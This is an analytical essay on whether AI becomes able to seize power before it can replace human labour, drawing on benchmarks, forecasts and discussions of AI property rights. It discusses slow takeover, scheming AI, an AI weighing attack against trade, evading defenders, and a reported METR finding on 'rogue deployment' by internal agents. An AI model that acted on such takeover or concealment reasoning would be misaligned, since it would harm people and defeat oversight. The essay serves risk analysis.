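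But choosing 12 from trade over 10 from an attack makes sense only if an AI that attacks in the last round loses its earlier profits. If it could keep them, it would trade for two rounds, attack in the third and finish with 18. Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights might only postpone the conflict until the AI was strong enough to win easily. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to spend their wealth on weapons and political influence. They would also invest in defences. Even a shutdown system that worked only some of the time could be enough to deter an attack, because attacking would remain risky.

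They use a war over a fixed stock of resources to show why a balance of power matters. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of the resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 40%. Now suppose the AI would win 95% of the time and war would destroy only 5%. The AI could then expect about 90% from fighting, and people about 5%. Some peaceful divisions would still be better for both sides, but all of them would leave people with less than a tenth of the resources.

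The terms might not last either. If the AI accepted half of everything today but could expect to take 90% by force in two years, it would have a reason to break the agreement then, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Neither side can guarantee that it will keep the agreement later, and no court could enforce it. The case for trade therefore weakens if the AI spends years turning a risky attack into a nearly certain success.

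Salib and Goldstein think that this middle period could last a long time, because even an AI that was better than people at everything could profit from trading with them. If its time was very valuable for research, it would do better to pay people to look after its servers. Lee expects people to remain necessary for awkward physical jobs for a long time, which supports this. Trade could still stop being worthwhile if the AI was mainly short of energy or something else that people need to survive, since keeping them alive would then use up resources worth more to the AI than their work.

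In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a forum post about an early version of the proposal, Barnett (2024) wrote that the proposal matched many of his own thoughts. He argued more broadly in January 2025, in the discussion beneath the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that the Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's power without necessarily making individual aristocrats worse off. In an economy run by AI, he argued, people could live on their property as retired people live on savings today. He added that every individual is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, but few people live in fear of it because the law protects them.

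Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what would make a superintelligent AI obey such laws, since chimpanzees could never have used a legal system to keep humans out of their forests. Barnett's comparison is weaker on this point. The law protects one weak person partly because nobody else is strong enough to do without the same protection. AIs might keep property law for similar reasons, to settle disputes among themselves, but they could still exclude people from it.

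Turner also expected AIs to earn more on their investments than people and eventually own nearly everything. If people began with 90% of all wealth and earned 5% a year while AIs earned 10%, the AIs would own half after about 47 years. By then people would be much less powerful but roughly ten times richer, so both men could be right. But people might hire AI to manage their money and earn the higher return too.

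Property rights for AI could therefore make a sudden takeover less likely and a gradual loss of influence more likely. Fabien Roger, by contrast, listed several conditions that make gradual disempowerment unlikely, including withholding strong property rights from AI that people cannot yet trust. Which policy is safer depends partly on whether AI without any rights is already strong enough to threaten people. If it isn't, giving it wealth creates a new danger to reduce a risk of sudden takeover that is still very small.

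### Slow takeover or gradual disempowerment

If an AI gathered influence patiently, the process would look much like gradual disempowerment to an outside observer. But gradual disempowerment involves no coordinated seizure of power. An AI that encouraged it as part of a plan to gain control would be carrying out a slow takeover, even if it broke no law until the end.

A slow takeover differs from gradual disempowerment in that it depends on an AI deliberately steering it. If that AI were replaced with an honest one that did the same work equally well, the takeover would stop, but gradual disempowerment would continue because firms and governments would have the same incentives as before. Better ways of detecting deception would therefore help against a slow takeover but would do little about competition between firms.

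Some cases fall between the two. Carlsmith's earlier report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes AI that aims to disempower humanity, or to benefit from its disempowerment, from AI that only wants more freedom and resources for itself. Thousands of systems of the second kind could gradually reduce human control without any of them planning to. An AI might also gather influence because its owners had told it to expand their business, and plan a takeover only once it noticed that one would work. In that case, nobody could observe when gradual disempowerment became a takeover.

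Whether an AI obeys the law is a poor test of whether it is taking over. In the discussion beneath *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's argument, Barnett said he had been objecting to predictions of violent or unlawful takeover, and conceded that his objection did not address a lawful one in which people voluntarily hand over control. An AI that advised the legislature could lawfully gain a great deal of power, and might help write the laws that allowed it.

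If a misaligned AI chose to wait, people could lose most of their jobs and influence before any open seizure of power. The preemption argument would then be wrong about the order of events, but still right that the slow process continued only as long as the AI allowed. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most people would have no way to tell until mid-2030 that a takeover was under way.

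## Which measurements would show what is ahead?

Once an AI had openly seized power, it would be too late to prepare for whichever capability came first. Finding out earlier requires tests of what AI can do and records of how people use it. No single test measures the full ability to replace human labour or to seize power. Existing tests measure parts of each ability on different scales, so it is easy to compare their results badly.

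### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose AI passed 90% of a set of hacking exercises and completed 16% of a set of freelance projects. The exercises might be easier, so these scores would not show that AI was closer to taking over than to replacing workers. A fair comparison would measure both kinds of work on one scale, such as how many hours a person would need to do each task.

The tasks would also have to resemble real jobs and a real takeover attempt. Most jobs involve other people, unclear instructions or physical work, and a takeover would involve opponents who fight back, so a test that leaves these out will make AI look closer to being able to replace labour or seize power than it is. Finally, AI's ability and its use would have to be measured separately, because deployment lags behind ability.

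### Tests of ordinary work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and web apps. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects, which average about 25 hours of professional work and $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

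When the index began, the best agent completed 2.5% of jobs. About eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best agent's ratio of successes to failures grew about 7.5-fold. If that ratio kept growing at the same pace, the best agent would complete about 59% of jobs in early 2027 and 91% by the end of that year. The trend is weak because it rests on two data points, but they show that a low score may not stay low for long.

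OpenAI's GDPval covers shorter tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average, in 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers and film editors. An expert in the occupation ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the comparisons. The score a model needs to match a human expert depends on how often the graders declare a tie. If they declared a tie 20% of the time, two equally good experts would each score 60%, so 74% suggests that the model's work was better than the typical expert's.

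Appearance may account for some of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reported that in 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text work and 48% on slide presentations. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference. Graders may have rewarded attractive layout, or the plain-text tasks may have been harder.

So a model could beat experts on GDPval and still fail most of the freelance projects. The projects are longer, and many require the AI to judge images, sound or three-dimensional designs. Neither test includes much of what surrounds a task in a real job. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that AI that improves on such tests will probably also become more useful, but that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can do whole jobs. Both tests also leave out physical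 work, so even a perfect score on both would not show displacement capability.

A larger study suggests that the underlying ability improves gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks that involve text. It found that AI improved across most of the tasks at once, with little sign of it suddenly mastering a narrow group of them. This supports the view that automation will come with some warning, though only for tasks that a language model can attempt.

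### Time horizons

For research and programming, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR has people do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) put the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

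*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week by November, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. Two more years at that rate would extend the horizon to tasks that take a person about 4,000 hours, or two working years.

The tasks behind this figure are mostly software, machine learning and security problems that a computer can grade, and the result carries over poorly to other work. Opus 4.6, for example, completed only about 4% of the freelance projects, although these take an average of 25 hours, just twice its time horizon. Some projects are much longer than average, but length alone is unlikely to explain such a low score.

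The same gap appears inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply that the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

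These numbers understate the AI's ability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore probably around two hours. Success on real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, which would make the 80% horizon much shorter than the 50% horizon. One explanation, which Naam considers, is that some of the tasks people assign are impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall, and its 80% horizon would be very short however capable it was.

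The ratio between two horizons also exaggerates the gap in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Lengthening a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of staff tasks, the internal horizons could soon lengthen a good deal without a large gain in ability.

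Even within AI research, results vary widely by task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex programming for running finished models. OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement is compatible with the later figures if the intern often fails and the person directing it notices the failures.

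### Why measurement is getting harder

METR changed its tests in November 2026. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that progress has also become more difficult to measure. This is partly because models now fail few of the tasks. Understanding AI explains that METR locates a model's horizon between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, so it needs some of each. Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

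Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the rate of progress in Faisal's report, tasks of that length could become too easy to measure AI's abilities within months.

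The times people take to do the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be too low or too high by a factor of 2.3 if the people who set those times were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis, so METR's figures are better evidence of how fast AI is improving at these tasks than of how long a task it can do today.

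Progress is harder to measure on work that no computer can grade. The update added tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Verbal grades like these can show that AI has improved, but they can't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

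Replacing workers and seizing power both take judgement. If an AI's judgement stopped improving, it could keep setting records on tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and hacking, without coming much closer to being able to replace workers or seize power.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes an AI company's software engineers. They want to predict when such a company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI for coding, and nobody knows what time horizon that would require. Kokotajlo guessed that it would require an uplift of about 20. He also guessed that the uplift was 2 in August 2026 and that the part above 1 doubled every five months. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months, so the date would be May 2028.

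The starting figure is very uncertain. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and one of 4 gives September 2027. Better experiments are becoming difficult because many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to time any one task, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

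### A high ceiling and an unreliable floor

Most tests measure whether a model can do a task, not whether it does it every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), measures this consistency with 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. A model passes a group only if it answers each variant correctly four times out of four, which makes 16 correct answers in total.

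The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but passed an average of 86% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most groups, at 92%. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93% of single answers right but passed 74% of the groups.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of the groups. The best models do better because their mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. The inconsistent mistakes are easier to fix, since a user can run the model several times and take the most common answer. Even checking with another company's model may not catch the consistent ones. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly answering the other three correctly.

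The exam does not show that people are more reliable than models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had defeated at least one model and that at least three out of four people had solved. Even on this selection, individual people answered 91% of questions correctly, less than the best models. Nobody asked people four versions of the same question, so their consistency is unknown. People and models do fail differently. Visual mistakes caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little with them. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the pass rate on mathematical and similar groups from 55% to 98%, but on visual ones only from 67% to 70%.

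### Whether unreliability protects jobs more than it prevents a takeover

An AI that succeeds at something 60% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 13% chance of succeeding all four times. Unreliability therefore holds back the replacement of workers more than it holds back hacking, where one success can be enough. AI's weakness in vision widens this difference, because it is a serious problem for a robot in a kitchen but hardly affects a program attacking a server.

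Other parts of a takeover leave even less room for error than most jobs do. A shop assistant can give the wrong change once a week and keep the job, but an AI that sent its accomplices one incriminating message a week would probably lose its chance to seize power. Employers can also start automating before an AI is reliable by paying people to check its work. An AI plotting against its developers could have its plans checked only by copies of itself, which would tend to share its blind spots.

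An unreliable AI might steal passwords long before it could run a warehouse, but a long secret campaign could demand more consistency than running the warehouse. Unreliability favours an early takeover only if the AI can seize power through steps that it can safely retry when they fail. A test of this would have to count how often an agent gives itself away as well as how often it succeeds.

### What the companies' safety frameworks track

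AI companies have written frameworks listing the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra precautions. These include abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automating AI research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. These abilities correspond fairly well to Bostrom's routes to power, except for strategy, which is also the hardest to test.

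Anthropic set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026. Cotra explains that a model crosses it when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to more computing power. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's assessment of the company.

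When a model crosses a threshold, the company has generally committed to strengthening security and safeguards and explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But each company writes its own thresholds, can revise them, and largely judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

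The frameworks have no threshold for replacing workers. OpenAI built GDPval but is not obliged to act on any score. This is because a company can guard a dangerous model against theft, whereas job losses result from decisions by thousands of its customers. A company that followed its framework perfectly would react to early signs of takeover capability, but its models could become able to replace workers without any formal response. People worried about gradual disempowerment would need other warning signs.

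### What outsiders cannot see

Most public measurements are of models that anyone can buy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, and notes that its measurements may come some time after a model's release or not at all. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the newest public measurement would be about a third of the best internal one. This gap would be largest when progress was fastest, which is also when the measurements would matter most.

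Some of the most relevant evidence exists only inside AI companies. For the study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents in use at AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge. This is far short of taking over a country, but it is an early step in that direction, and data on payrolls or freelance projects could not reveal it.

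Companies also decide how much of this evidence to release. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about its research, while OpenAI has published measurements of its agents' use and cost, and of the experiments its researchers run. Naam wants companies to compete over how much they disclose. Until they do, outsiders will be better able to tell when AI is close to replacing human labour than when it is close to being able to seize power. A lack of alarming public evidence will therefore be a better reason to think that AI is not close to replacing workers than that it is not close to being able to take over.

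### What each view predicts

The table shows roughly what the three main views imply for the two years to the end of 2028. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts by people who hold these views.

| | Takeover capability comes first | Broad automation comes first | People lose control either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects and GDPval | AI improves but still fails many long or visual tasks | AI completes nearly all of them | Any score high enough for institutions to rely on AI |
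| Research and judgement | AI runs a company's research with few people | People still choose directions and check results | No particular result |
| Hacking and concealment | AI stays hidden from defenders who are looking for it | Defenders usually catch it | No particular result |
| Work and influence | Employment changes little | Several industries cut many jobs | People stop overruling AI, with or without large job losses |
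| Would count against the view | AI completes 90% of freelance projects and employers cut jobs widely, while it still needs people for research and defenders still catch it | AI runs a company's research while completing under half of freelance projects, and employment is normal | AI does much of the work, but people keep their income and regularly reverse its decisions |

If the freelance trend continued, AI would pass 90% by the end of 2027, and that measurement alone would soon not be enough to distinguish the first two views. It would then be more useful to look at physical work and at whether employers were cutting jobs. Normal employment would be ambiguous, however, because AI may be able to do work that employers have been slow to give it.

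The abilities might also arrive almost together, as the AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply. AI would then pass the research and office tests within a few months of each other, and an annual survey could miss which it passed first. Frequent tests of the same internal models on both kinds of work would be more likely to show the order.

Tests of ability are least informative about the third view, which concerns who makes the decisions. A bank could record how often its managers reject the AI's recommendations, and how well the bank copes when it switches the AI off for a day. If rejections fell because the advice had improved, the bank should still cope without the AI. But its managers would have lost much of their control if the bank could no longer open its branches, regardless of how the AI scored on tests of ability.
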